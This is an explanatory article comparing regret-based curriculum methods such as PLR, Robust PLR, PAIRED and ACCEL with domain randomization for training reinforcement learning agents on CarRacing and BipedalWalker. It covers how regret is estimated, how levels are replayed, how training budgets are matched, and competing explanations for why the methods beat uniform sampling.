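# Regret-based curricula versus domain randomization in car racing and bipedal walking

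## The car racing and bipedal walking tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn higher numerical rewards. Most simulators can produce endless variations on a task, such as new race tracks or stretches of rough ground, so researchers have to choose which ones the program practises on. The simplest method is to choose at random. Since about 2020, researchers have also tried choosing the variations where the program seems to fall furthest short of the best it could do, a shortfall they call regret. They have tested whether this trains a better driver or walker than random selection does, using CarRacing, in which a simulated car has to complete a lap of a track, and BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground without falling over.

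### Levels, return and regret

One concrete version of a task is a *level*: one particular track, or one particular stretch of terrain. Its parameters describe its general character, for instance how tall the obstacles may be. Where the parameters leave something open, a *seed* settles it. The seed is a number that starts the simulator's random number generator, so the same parameters with the same seed rebuild the same level every time, and with a new seed they build a different level of the same kind. (Papers in this field also say "seed" when they mean one of several repeated training runs, which is a separate matter.)

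The agent being trained is the *student*. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in one episode, which is one attempt at one level. In both tasks, the student learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of recent experience and shifts the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected. PPO limits the size of each shift so that one unusual batch is unlikely to ruin a working policy.

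*Domain randomization* (DR) draws every training level uniformly from the permitted range of parameters, regardless of what the student can do. The resulting levels are not necessarily spread evenly in difficulty. For example, if obstacle height ranges from 0 to 5 and the student can only clear obstacles lower than 1, it can clear one in five on average, and that share rises only if the student improves. The term also has a different meaning in the standard car racing software, which can cause confusion. According to Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* documentation, the "domain_randomize" option changes only the colour of the road and the background.

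Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, define *regret* on a level as a difference between two expected returns:

regret = V(best possible policy on that level) − V(student's policy on that level)

Here V is the expected return, with later rewards slightly discounted. If the best possible driver would earn 900 on some track and the student earns 500, the student's regret there is 400. The definition matters most for levels that nobody can solve. In a maze with no route to the goal, every policy earns zero, so the regret is also zero. Choosing levels with high regret should therefore keep such mazes out of training, whereas choosing levels with low returns would fill training with them. Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated level, so every practical method uses an estimate.

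The two ways of choosing levels are then compared by *zero-shot transfer*, which is how well the student does on test levels without further training.

### CarRacing

CarRacing comes from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments. The student receives a 96 by 96 pixel colour image of the car and road from above. The top 84 rows show only the car's immediate surroundings, so most of the track is out of view at any moment, and the bottom 12 rows show a dashboard. The student outputs three continuous values: steering between −1 and 1, gas between 0 and 1, and brake between 0 and 1.

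In Jiang and colleagues' version, the car repeats each chosen action for 8 simulator steps, so their 5 million training steps amount to 40 million simulator steps. A training episode lasts at most 1000 simulator steps, so the student has at most 125 decisions to complete the track.

The simulator divides the road into L tiles. The car earns 1000/L points the first time it touches each tile and loses 0.1 at every step, so a complete lap scores 1000 points minus the time penalty, regardless of the track's length. In the Farama Foundation's example, a lap of 732 steps scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. A car that has covered 70 percent of the tiles when a 2000-step limit runs out scores 700 − 200 = 500, and a car that never moves finishes well below zero. The standard environment also deducts 100 points for leaving the playing field. Jiang and colleagues removed the 100-point penalty, though an episode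 still ends if the car strays too far from the road.

The environment is useful for comparing curricula because of how it generates tracks. Jiang and colleagues replaced the original track generator with one based on Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. Their generator places 12 control points at random within a fixed distance of the centre of a square field, draws a closed curve from them with preset limits on how sharply it can bend, and lays the road along the curve. Twelve pairs of coordinates therefore determine the whole track. Methods that train a level generator instead of sampling tracks at random have it place the 12 points one at a time on a 10 by 10 grid, without using any cell twice.

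Choosing points uniformly at random does not produce a uniform spread of driving problems. Jiang and colleagues describe DR's tracks as average in complexity, with few sharp turns. This is roughly what one would expect, since a hairpin, unlike a gentle bend, requires several points to land in the right arrangement.

### BipedalWalker

The walker is a hull on two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* documentation lists 24 numbers that the student observes: four for the tilt and motion of the hull, eight for the angles and speeds of the joints, two for whether each leg touches the ground, and ten lidar readings of the distance to the terrain ahead. The observations don't include the walker's position on the course. The student controls the walker with four continuous values, one for each motor.

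Forward progress earns reward, up to a little over 300 points for reaching the far end. Motor effort reduces the reward slightly. If the hull touches the ground, the student loses 100 points and the episode ends. A return near 300 means the robot crossed the course, a return near zero usually means it stayed upright but made little progress, and a return near −100 means it fell almost immediately. Standing still scores better than trying to walk and soon falling, so the student may learn to stand still on terrain where most attempts end in a fall.

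The fall penalty also means that regret can be positive on impossible levels. If a terrain has a pit too wide for any walker to cross, a student that walks into it loses 100 points that it would have kept by stopping at the edge, so its regret is roughly 100. In the maze example, regret on impossible levels was zero because every failure earned the same return. In bipedal walking, falling scores lower than stopping, so a method that selects levels for high regret may keep using an impassable terrain until the student learns to stop before the pit.

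The standard environment comes in two versions. The normal one has slightly uneven ground, and the harder one, *Hardcore*, adds stumps, pits and stairs and allows 2000 steps instead of 1600. For research on curricula the terrain has to be adjustable. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, took a modified Hardcore from earlier work and opened up all eight of its terrain parameters. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains what they control:

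- The stump parameters set how tall the stumps are.
- The pit gap parameters set how wide the pits are.
- The stair parameters set the height of the steps and how many there are.
- Roughness sets how sharply the ground may shift up or down from one point to the next.

Eight parameters control the terrain. Stump height, stair height and pit gap each have a minimum and a maximum, while the number of stair steps and the roughness have one parameter each. Within these limits, the seed determines the specific terrain. For example, with a minimum stump height of 1 and a maximum of 3, the simulator draws stump heights uniformly between 1 and 3. If the minimum equals the maximum, every stump has the same height. To reuse a particular terrain, a method must store the seed along with the eight parameters, as Parker-Holder and colleagues' code does.

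In the bipedal walking task, domain randomization (DR) draws each parameter uniformly between the bottom of its range and a fixed maximum: 5 for stump height and stair height, 9 for the number of steps, and 10 for roughness and pit gap. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same maxima to train its walkers. By contrast, the Stump Tracks terrain in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) varies only the spacing of the stumps and their mean height, which is capped at 3.

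### The test levels

For driving, the test set is *CarRacing-F1*, 20 tracks that Jiang and colleagues copied from real Formula One circuits, including Monza, Silverstone, Spa-Francorchamps and the Nürburgring. They left out the Japanese and Canadian circuits, where the track overlaps. The test tracks are longer than any in training, with limits of 1500 to 2500 steps rather than 1000. Jiang and colleagues call them strictly out-of-distribution because no Bézier curve with only 12 control points can reproduce them, which means DR could never generate them.

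That is true of each circuit as a whole but less clearly true of its parts. The student sees only the road around the car, and Jiang and colleagues note that random Bézier tracks occasionally contain hairpins or two stretches of road running side by side, as the Formula One circuits do. On the test tracks, the student probably meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar corners, in longer and denser sequences than in training.

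Walking agents are usually tested on six terrains: the normal course, Hardcore, and four courses that each isolate one kind of difficulty. Parker-Holder and colleagues set these four courses to a stump height of 2, a stair height of 2 with 5 steps, a pit width of 5, and a roughness of 5, all well below the training maxima.

Hardcore's obstacle sizes are built into its code, so checking whether Hardcore also lies inside the training range requires reading that code. *gmgn 0.4.3* on docs.rs, a port of the standard environment to another programming language, shows how the program generates the course. Stretches of grass alternate with obstacles, and for each obstacle the program randomly picks a stump, a pit or a flight of stairs, then a size. The sizes vary very little, as the last column here shows.

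| Terrain property | Training maximum | Isolated test | Hardcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Pit gap | 10 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Stair height | 5 | 2 | 1, up or down |
| Stair steps | 9 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Roughness | 10 | 5 | as on the normal course |

If the adjustable walker measures obstacles in the same units as the environment it derives from, Hardcore is well within the adjustable walker's range. Its pits and stairs are even milder than those in the courses that test each obstacle alone. Hardcore's difficulty must therefore come largely from the mixture, since the robot has to cope with whichever obstacle comes next.

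So "held-out" means different things in the two tasks. *TRACED* (2025), a later study on the same walker, describes its six test terrains as held-out. The student doesn't train on those specific courses, but they fall within the training range, so DR could generate terrain very much like Hardcore in any episode. In car racing, DR cannot generate the Formula One circuits used for testing.

A bad score can mean different things in the two tasks. A driver that does well on ordinary random tracks but badly at Monza has failed to generalize to a new track. A walker that does badly on stumps of height 2, after training on heights from 0 to 5, probably never properly learned that part of its training range. Regret-based selection might help with either problem, but the walking tests mostly measure the second.

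A course inside the training range can still be rare in training. Each isolated course has only one kind of obstacle, so several of the eight parameters are zero at once. That puts it at the very edge of the parameter space, where uniform sampling will almost never produce it. The isolated courses also count as inside the range only when the full set of parameters is used. Parker-Holder and colleagues also ran a smaller version with five parameters and no stairs, and they note that the stairs course falls outside that version's training distribution.

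Both teams also used test environments to choose their settings. Jiang and colleagues picked their training settings by average return on three of the 20 Formula One tracks (Italy, Singapore and Germany), and Parker-Holder and colleagues tuned their basic walker on Hardcore. Both teams tuned the PPO settings on students training under DR and then used the same settings for the regret-based methods, which if anything favours DR. But the methods that replay levels have extra settings with no counterpart in DR, such as how many levels to store and how often to return to them, and both teams tuned those as well.

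## How regret-based methods choose training levels

Regret-based methods have to estimate regret because the simulator doesn't provide the best possible return on a level, and that return differs between levels. Even a perfect driver needs more time on a track full of hairpins than on a gentle loop, so it loses more points to the time penalty. Finding the best possible return would mean training a separate agent to perfection on every candidate level, and a curriculum goes through thousands of them.

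### Three estimates of regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the perfect agent with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains two students side by side: the *protagonist*, which is the one that counts at test time, and the *antagonist*. Both play the same level several times, and the gap between them stands in for regret:

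estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

This estimate is too low wherever the antagonist is weak. If neither student can get round a track, the gap is close to zero, even if a better driver would score highly. Comparing one student's best run with the other's average pushes the estimate up. Two identical students that each score 400, 500 and 600 in three attempts would show a gap of 100.

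Dennis and colleagues worried that if the antagonist stopped improving, it would hold back the curriculum. They tried letting whichever agent was doing best be the antagonist, but this worked less well in their maze experiments.

The other two estimates need only one student. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a *value function*, V, which predicts how much return is still to come from the current state. Its errors cost nothing extra to collect. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level by the average size of these errors, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. A year later, Jiang and colleagues argued that this does not generally correspond to regret and can steer training toward policies with erratic returns. One of their replacements, *positive value loss*, counts only the errors in the student's favour:

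score = (1/T) × Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) × δₖ , 0 )

The symbols mean the following:

- T is the number of steps in the episode. The outer sum runs over every step t, and the inner sum runs from step t to the end.
- δₖ is the prediction error at step k, equal to rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). Here rₖ is the reward at that step, and sₖ and sₖ₊₁ are the states before and after it.
- γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.99 in both tasks.
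- λ controls how quickly later errors lose weight, and is 0.9 in both tasks.

Suppose the value function predicts 200 more points, the student collects 5, and the value function then predicts 210 more from the next state. The error is 5 + 0.99 × 210 − 200 = 12.9. The inner sum adds the errors from that step onward, weighting each 0.891 times as much as the one before, so an error ten steps later counts about a third as much. If the total is negative, the step contributes nothing.

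Positive value loss can misjudge regret because it compares the student's returns with the student's own predictions. If a walker stops in front of every tall stump, its value function soon learns to predict the near-zero return it gets, so the score is near zero too. A capable walker might earn 300 there, which would make the true regret about 300. Positive value loss can also overestimate regret. The student samples its actions from its policy during training, so its returns vary even on a fixed level, and some will exceed the prediction even when there is nothing left to learn.

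Jiang and colleagues (2020) treat the first of these biases as useful. The errors are small when the outcome is predictable, either because the level is far beyond the student or because the student has mastered it. They should be largest in between, where the student sometimes succeeds, and those levels may be the best to practise on. This is a reasonable argument for the score, but it concerns intermediate difficulty rather than regret.

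The other replacement, *maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC), compares the prediction with the highest return the student has ever earned on that level. For tasks with frequent rewards, such as driving, the score is simply

score = R_max − V(s₀)

where R_max is the record and s₀ is the starting state. A record doesn't get worse when the policy does, which removes some of the dependence on the current student. But it is still the student's own record. If the best run so far earned 600, the prediction is 450 and a perfect driver would earn 900, the score is 150 where the true regret is around 450. A lucky run has the reverse effect, because it raises the score until the value function catches up, which may never happen.

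Jiang and colleagues chose the regret estimate by experiment rather than from theory, searching over scoring functions separately for each method. In car racing, they selected positive value loss for PLR and Robust PLR, but MaxMC for REPAIRED. The walking experiments in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* use positive value loss for both Robust PLR and ACCEL.

### Five algorithms

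*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR) gets its new levels from the same random generator as DR. What it adds is a memory. Each episode goes as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the *replay rate*, the method picks a stored level. Otherwise it draws a new one at random.
2. The student plays the level, and PPO updates the policy with the results.
3. The method scores the level from the same episode.
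4. A replayed level gets its new score in place of the old one. A new level enters the buffer if there is room or if its score is high enough to displace another.

Jiang and colleagues used a replay rate of 0.5 for driving, so half the episodes still came directly from uniform sampling. The method does not edit the levels.

*Robust PLR* changes only the second step. The student still plays the new random levels, but only to give them a score, and PPO discards the experience. All learning happens on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since the student trains on less data. Their reason is that random levels reward a policy for doing well on ordinary layouts, and the student may give up some performance on rare, difficult ones in exchange. (The walking results in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* use the label "PLR" for this robust version.)

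In *PAIRED*, a third network, the *generator*, builds every level by placing a track's control points or setting the terrain parameters, so there is no buffer. Both students play the level, and the gap between their returns is the generator's reward. PPO then updates all three networks. Jiang and colleagues train the students on ordinary returns, but in Dennis and colleagues' pseudocode the students also train on the gap.

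When quick solutions earn more reward, a generator trained to maximize regret should favor the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails, rather than the hardest level it can build. The antagonist scores highest on easy levels, so this choice gives the largest gap between the two agents' scores. Once the protagonist learns that level, the gap closes and the generator has to find a harder one.

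In practice, the generator has to learn this by trial and error while both students change, so it adapts slowly. It can also exploit differences between the students that have little to do with difficulty. In car racing, Jiang and colleagues found that it drifted toward simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposes fixing PAIRED with bonuses that keep the networks' choices varied, and with behavioural cloning, in which one student learns to imitate the other.

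REPAIRED combines PAIRED's generator with Robust PLR's buffer. On a new level, both students play, but only the generator learns. On a replay, each student draws a level from its own buffer and learns from it. Scores from both kinds of episode determine which levels each buffer keeps. The buffers let training switch quickly between old levels even though the generator changes slowly. However, the generator gets fewer updates than in PAIRED.

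*ACCEL* also builds on Robust PLR, and it is the only one of the five that edits levels. In bipedal walking, training starts from a partly filled buffer of easy terrain, with stumps and steps no higher than 0.4, pits no wider than 0.8 and roughness of at most 0.6. The replay rate is 0.9, so in about nine out of ten episodes the student replays a stored terrain and learns from it. The method then makes three small random changes to a copy of that terrain, and the student plays the edited copy without learning. The method scores both versions and adds the edited one to the buffer if its score is high enough. In the remaining episodes, the method tests new terrains from the generator, again without the student learning from them.

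Each edit picks one of the eight parameters at random and moves it up or down. The change is 0.2 for stump or stair height, 0.4 for pit gap, one step for the stairs, and a random amount up to 0.6 for roughness. Raising the maximum stump height from 0.4 to its limit of 5 therefore takes at least 23 edits to that parameter. A difficult terrain is usually the result of many successive edits, and each earlier version had to score well enough to stay in the buffer. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that editing only works if similar terrains have similar regret. If a small change to a useful terrain usually made it useless, editing would be no better than sampling at random.

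The theoretical case for PAIRED, Robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL is a *minimax-regret* guarantee. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the student nor whatever chooses the levels can do better by changing alone, the student's worst regret across all levels is as low as any policy can achieve. The proofs assume that the levels maximize true regret rather than an estimate of it, and they do not show that training reaches the equilibrium.

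Plain PLR has a weaker guarantee. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, its worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2 × (1 − replay rate) × (highest possible return − lowest possible return). At a replay rate of 0.5, that margin equals the whole range of possible returns, so any policy would satisfy the bound. Robust PLR removes this problem by not training on random levels.

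### Which stored level comes next

PLR, Robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL all use the same rule to pick a level for replay. It mixes two probabilities:

P = (1 − ρ) × score term + ρ × staleness term

A level's *staleness* is the number of episodes since the student last played it. The staleness term is the level's staleness divided by the total staleness of all stored levels. The *staleness coefficient*, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of this term.

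Staleness matters because a score describes the student as it was when it last played the level. A track that was difficult 5,000 episodes ago may be easy now, and the only way to find out is to play it again. In the 2020 experiments on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, Jiang and colleagues found that combining scores and staleness worked better than uniform sampling, while using either alone did considerably worse.

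The score term is

h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β)

where Sᵢ is the level's score, the sum covers all stored levels, and β is a *temperature*. With *proportional* priority, h is the score itself. With *rank* priority, h is 1/rank, so the highest-scoring level gets 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. A low temperature exaggerates the differences.

The two tasks use very different settings. Car racing has proportional priority, a temperature of 1 and ρ = 0.7. Walking has rank priority, a temperature of 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. Take a buffer with just three levels:

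| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Episodes since last played | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Replay probability, car racing settings | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Replay probability, walking settings | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The scores add up to 1 and the ages to 100, so the scores can be used directly and the ages divided by 100. For car racing, level A gets 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and level C gets 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. The stalest level gets a higher value than the highest-scoring one, even though its score is only a sixth as high.

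The walking settings use a temperature of 0.1, which raises 1/rank to the tenth power. Level A keeps a weight of 1, while level B's weight falls to 1/1024 and level C's to 1/59,049. Level A therefore gets almost all of the score term and ends up with 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.55. Levels B and C get almost nothing beyond their share for staleness.

Much the same happens in a full-sized buffer. In walking, nearly half of all replays go to whichever terrain currently has the top score, though each replay gives that terrain a new score, which may drop it from the top. In car racing, a track with average staleness and twice the average score is only 1.3 times as likely to be replayed as an average track, so once a track is in the buffer, its score has little influence on how often the student trains on it.

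Car racing replay still differs from uniform sampling because the buffer has already filtered the levels by score. When the buffer is full, the method finds the stored level with the lowest replay probability and replaces it only if the new level's score is higher, so the buffer doesn't always keep the highest-scoring levels. With the car racing settings, level A in the example has the lowest replay probability, so a new level would have to score above 0.6 to replace it, even though C scores only 0.1. In a buffer of thousands of levels, the one with the lowest replay probability will more often be a low-scoring level that the student has just played.

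By a rough calculation from the published settings, score-based selection is also far stricter in walking, where it changes uniform sampling drastically, than in car racing, where the change is fairly small. In car racing, the buffer holds 8,000 tracks. A run of 5 million steps, with at most 125 steps per episode and half of the episodes on new tracks, produces at least 20,000 new tracks, so the buffer has room for at most two in five. The first 8,000 get in whatever their score. In walking, the buffer holds only 1,000 terrains, while Robust PLR samples at least 480,000 over a run, so there is room for at most one in 480.

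Later work still relies on this replay rule. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses it with prediction errors as the score, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels from its replay buffer.

### Two ways to match training budgets

DR trains on every step it simulates, whereas Robust PLR and ACCEL use about half of their steps only to score levels. Matching the methods on simulated steps therefore favours DR, while matching them on training steps favours Robust PLR and ACCEL.

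Jiang and colleagues gave every car racing method 5 million environment steps, including any steps used only for scoring. Sixteen copies of the simulator run in parallel for 125 steps before each round of PPO updates, so DR gets 2,500 rounds and Robust PLR, at a replay rate of 0.5, gets about 1,250. Matching the methods by steps therefore favours DR and plain PLR, and if Robust PLR still performs better, it does so with about half as many rounds of updates.

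Parker-Holder and colleagues gave each walking method the same number of *student updates*, 30,000, and did not count the steps used to score levels. One update uses 16 × 2,000 = 32,000 steps, so DR used 960 million steps in total. Robust PLR used 1.96 billion and ACCEL 2.07 billion. This comparison favours the replay methods, which get about twice as much simulation as DR.

Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates makes sense for finding out which levels students learn the most from, because each student then learns from the same amount of experience. If simulation uses most of the compute, comparing them after equal numbers of simulation steps is fairer, and DR could have had about 60,000 updates in the steps Robust PLR used for 30,000. A lead over DR in walking could therefore shrink under equal steps if DR was still improving when training stopped.

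## Three explanations of the gain over uniform sampling

If students trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL beat students trained with DR, the gain could come from regret, from the order of difficulty, or from the range that DR samples from. ACCEL uses regret, but it also starts on easy terrain and makes it harder in small steps, which DR does not do. If most of DR's range is impossible terrain, uniform sampling will do badly, and almost any kind of selection will look good by comparison. Researchers have argued for some of these explanations much more fully than for others.

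### Regret finds the useful levels

A student learns little from a track it already drives well, or from terrain it has no chance of crossing. The first explanation is that random generators produce too many such levels, and that scoring levels by regret picks out the rest.

In car racing, random sampling produces too many easy tracks. Jiang and colleagues show that Robust PLR selects the most challenging of the random tracks, and that these look more like human-designed circuits such as the Nürburgring. The student therefore practises more often on sharp bends, which the generator produces only occasionally. In Jiang and colleagues' maze experiments, selecting good levels from random samples worked better than training a generator. They suggest that in some tasks a level's regret depends on only a few aspects of its design, so random sampling finds high-regret levels fairly often.

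In bipedal walking, most random terrain is too hard. Suppose a walker can handle only the lowest fifth of the range for each of five properties (stump height, pit gap, stair height, number of steps and roughness), and the simulator draws each property independently. The walker could then cross about one terrain in 3,000. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that the other methods they tested struggled because a high proportion of the terrain was useless, with students learning to avoid falls rather than to walk.

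One could also filter terrain by hand. POET, an earlier method that evolves terrains and walkers together, keeps only terrains on which the return is between 50 and 300, a range specific to this task. Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that regret serves the same purpose in any environment, and that their terrains became harder even though their method has no explicit rule for selecting hard terrain.

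All this assumes that the score follows regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *No Regrets* using JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots must reach a goal without hitting anything. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across student success rates from 0% to 100%, and compared the usual scores with those rates. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was so noisy that it gave high priority to many mastered levels as well as the useful ones. They suspect that the student sees too little of its surroundings to predict its returns well, which makes both scores unreliable.

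They do not conclude that regret is the wrong target. When they scored levels by the student's failure rate and used only levels they knew to be solvable, which comes close to true regret, the students did well. With unsolvable levels included, the same score did badly because it favoured them. Their tasks end in success or failure, so the usual scores may behave differently in driving and walking, which have graded returns. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* similarly argues that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and adds that the problem gets worse as environments grow.

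### Regret that training cannot remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the student must turn left or right with no clue to where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. For each goal position, some policy earns 1, but no policy can earn 1 in both. A student that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1, and it cannot do better.

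If we add ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, regret on them can never exceed 0.9. A method that always picks the highest regret will therefore keep training on the T-mazes and neglect the ordinary ones, where the student could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. The minimax-regret guarantee does not prevent it, because a student that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none have the same worst-case regret of 1.

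Beukman and colleagues built this task and gave Robust PLR the exact regret of each level. It trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the student had to pull the correct lever out of 64. The correct lever was visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the student had to guess and the stakes were ten times as high. Guessing gives a regret of nearly 20 on the hidden levels, while regret on the visible levels is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost only on the hidden levels, and its students failed to pull the correct lever even when it was visible.

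They designed these tasks to produce the problem and acknowledge that it "has not been a major problem" in many earlier benchmarks. If one policy can do well on every level, no regret is irreducible, and the crude estimates in current methods make stagnation less likely anyway. Car racing probably has a little irreducible regret, since a driver who knew the whole track could prepare for bends still out of view. But a careful driver can complete the lap without that knowledge, so the effect should be far weaker than in the T-maze.

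*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) adds a second score, for novelty, to address stagnation. The method fits a statistical model to the situations and actions in the student's recent experience. A level scores highly if the student's run on it is improbable under that model. The chance of replaying a level is a weighted average of two probabilities, one based on regret and one on novelty.

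They conclude that ACCEL stays in a "comfort zone" in bipedal walking, replaying mostly easy to moderate terrain. They suggest irreducible regret on easy terrain as a possible cause but do not measure it. Parker-Holder and colleagues found that ACCEL's buffer held a growing share of extremely challenging terrain, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. However, they used the smaller five-parameter walker and trained for longer, which may explain some of the difference.

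In car racing, Teoh and colleagues found that adding novelty left the total estimated regret in the buffer unchanged or slightly higher. They reason that the student predicts its returns poorly in unfamiliar situations, which can produce a high positive value loss. If so, the standard score already rewards novelty to some extent, and any gain from using that score would not come entirely from regret.

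### Levels get harder step by step

The second explanation is that the student learns because levels start easy and gradually get harder, and that the exact score matters much less. A robot that can walk on flat ground will sometimes get over a low stump by luck, and PPO can then reinforce the actions that worked. If the stump is far too tall, every attempt fails and PPO has no success to reinforce.

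Liu and Chen develop this argument in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the levels as a network, with an arrow from each level to slightly harder versions of it. They assume that once the student has mastered one level, it can learn the next within a fixed number of training interactions, m. A path of 25 levels then takes at most 25m interactions, even if a beginner would have no hope of learning the last level directly. They think many effective curriculum methods already use such an order implicitly, and they cite ACCEL as an example. ACCEL fits this description only loosely, because its edits can make terrain easier as well as harder, and it does not wait for the student to master a terrain before editing it.

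Liu and Chen's method, PATH, starts by following random paths, without any regret score. It moves on when the student's average return passes a threshold, and abandons a path after too many failures. It switches to positive value loss only later. Liu and Chen argue that regret is high almost everywhere early in training, so the score is a poor guide to which levels to drop, and concentrating on a few levels leaves much of the space unexplored. Once random paths mostly lead back to familiar levels, the score becomes useful for finding what the student still can't do.

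Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, raise the simpler possibility that easy levels help whether or not anything selects them. They test this on four-legged robots with two versions of DR. One samples all terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other gives each terrain a random difficulty. Neither gets harder during training. If they match ACCEL, easy levels matter, but the result doesn't show that difficulty has to rise.

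Parker-Holder and colleagues concede part of the case for ordering, since in their ablation an easy start mattered more than editing for walking. But a supporter of regret can reply that the score produces the order, because regret decreases once the student masters a terrain. Ordering is also a less natural explanation in car racing, where Robust PLR has neither an easy start nor edits, so any progression from easy to hard tracks would have to come from the score.

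### The range contains enough learnable levels

The third explanation concerns DR more than the methods it is compared with. If the student can learn from a large share of random levels, uniform sampling is hard to improve on.

If q is that share, DR spends a fraction q of its training on useful levels. Perfect selection would raise the fraction to 1, so selection can multiply useful training by at most 1/q, which is a hundredfold gain when q is 1 percent but only twofold when q is 50 percent. Robust PLR with a replay rate of 0.5 would lose all of that twofold gain in a comparison at equal simulation steps, because it uses half its steps only for scoring. Modest changes to the range can change q greatly. The walker that could cross one in 3,000 random terrains could cross about one in 100 if every maximum were halved.

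This calculation gives all useful levels equal weight. A supporter of regret-based curricula would object that a student learns more from a track with a hairpin than from another gentle loop, even if the student can still improve a little on both.

Nobody among the researchers discussed here defends the range explanation in full. It draws on several findings and admissions:

- Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, reimplemented the main methods for mazes and reported "the surprising effectiveness of Domain Randomization", which kept up with the regret-based methods. DR's score varied with the maximum number of walls, but they do not credit the range for its success. They point out that their DR code differs from earlier code. A PLR-style routine runs each batch of levels for a fixed number of steps and then starts a new batch, which cuts off unfinished episodes, while theirs lets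 them continue. They also compared the methods at equal environment steps, which favours DR.
- Rutherford and colleagues found that the leading methods "fail to outperform" DR when several robots share a map. They blame the scores. When they instead chose levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, their students beat DR's. On their project page, Rutherford and colleagues also point to Kinetix, another project that used this selection rule and far outperformed DR. So they don't regard DR as unbeatable. They do warn that random generation may rarely produce valid levels when the space is vast.
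- Gilewicz and colleagues observe that changing only the distribution DR samples from changes how it compares with the other methods.
- Jiang and colleagues accept that their methods depend completely on the quality of the generator's levels, and that choosing parameters to suit a particular test can be difficult.

### What each explanation predicts

The researchers have not stated most of the predictions below themselves, but they follow fairly directly from the arguments.

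| Comparison | If regret matters most | If ordering matters most | If the range matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR against DR, same generator | Robust PLR wins in both tasks | Little gain in walking, since both start on the same random terrain | A small gain where most levels are learnable, a large one where few are |
| DR with an easy start | Some early benefit, but DR still falls behind methods that use regret | DR closes most of the gap to ACCEL, if difficulty then rises gradually | DR improves because more levels are learnable, and mixing in easy levels throughout works about as well |
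| A narrower or wider range | The lead shrinks in a narrow range but survives | DR suffers in a wide range, while methods that start easy are much less affected | The lead disappears in a range of mostly learnable levels |
| A rerun by another group | The ranking holds if the score tracks regret | ACCEL's lead holds if the easy start stays, even with another score | The ranking holds only with the same range and an equally good version of DR |

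The first comparison best isolates the effect of selection, but a clear win would not show whether the score worked by measuring regret or by favouring novelty or intermediate difficulty.

In the easy-start comparison, if DR trains on easy terrain and then jumps to the full range, it may fail for lack of intermediate levels. That would be evidence against an easy start alone as the explanation, but not against ordering. Testing a wider range is less informative than testing a narrower one, because all three explanations predict that DR will do worse on a wider range. They disagree more about the narrow range, where DR should catch up completely if the range caused the gap.

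The explanations are compatible in their weaker forms. Jiang and colleagues describe their methods as changing only the order in which the student visits levels. A wide range can make random levels mostly useless, an easy start can get the student walking, and selecting levels by regret can then focus training on whatever it still does badly. PATH deliberately combines all three. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the gain would persist if ACCEL kept its easy start and its edits but randomly chose which terrains to replay.

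## The gain on Formula One tracks

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues compared Robust PLR with domain randomization in car racing, using the same track generator for both. Agents trained with Robust PLR averaged 534 points on the Formula One tracks, against 341 for those trained with domain randomization.

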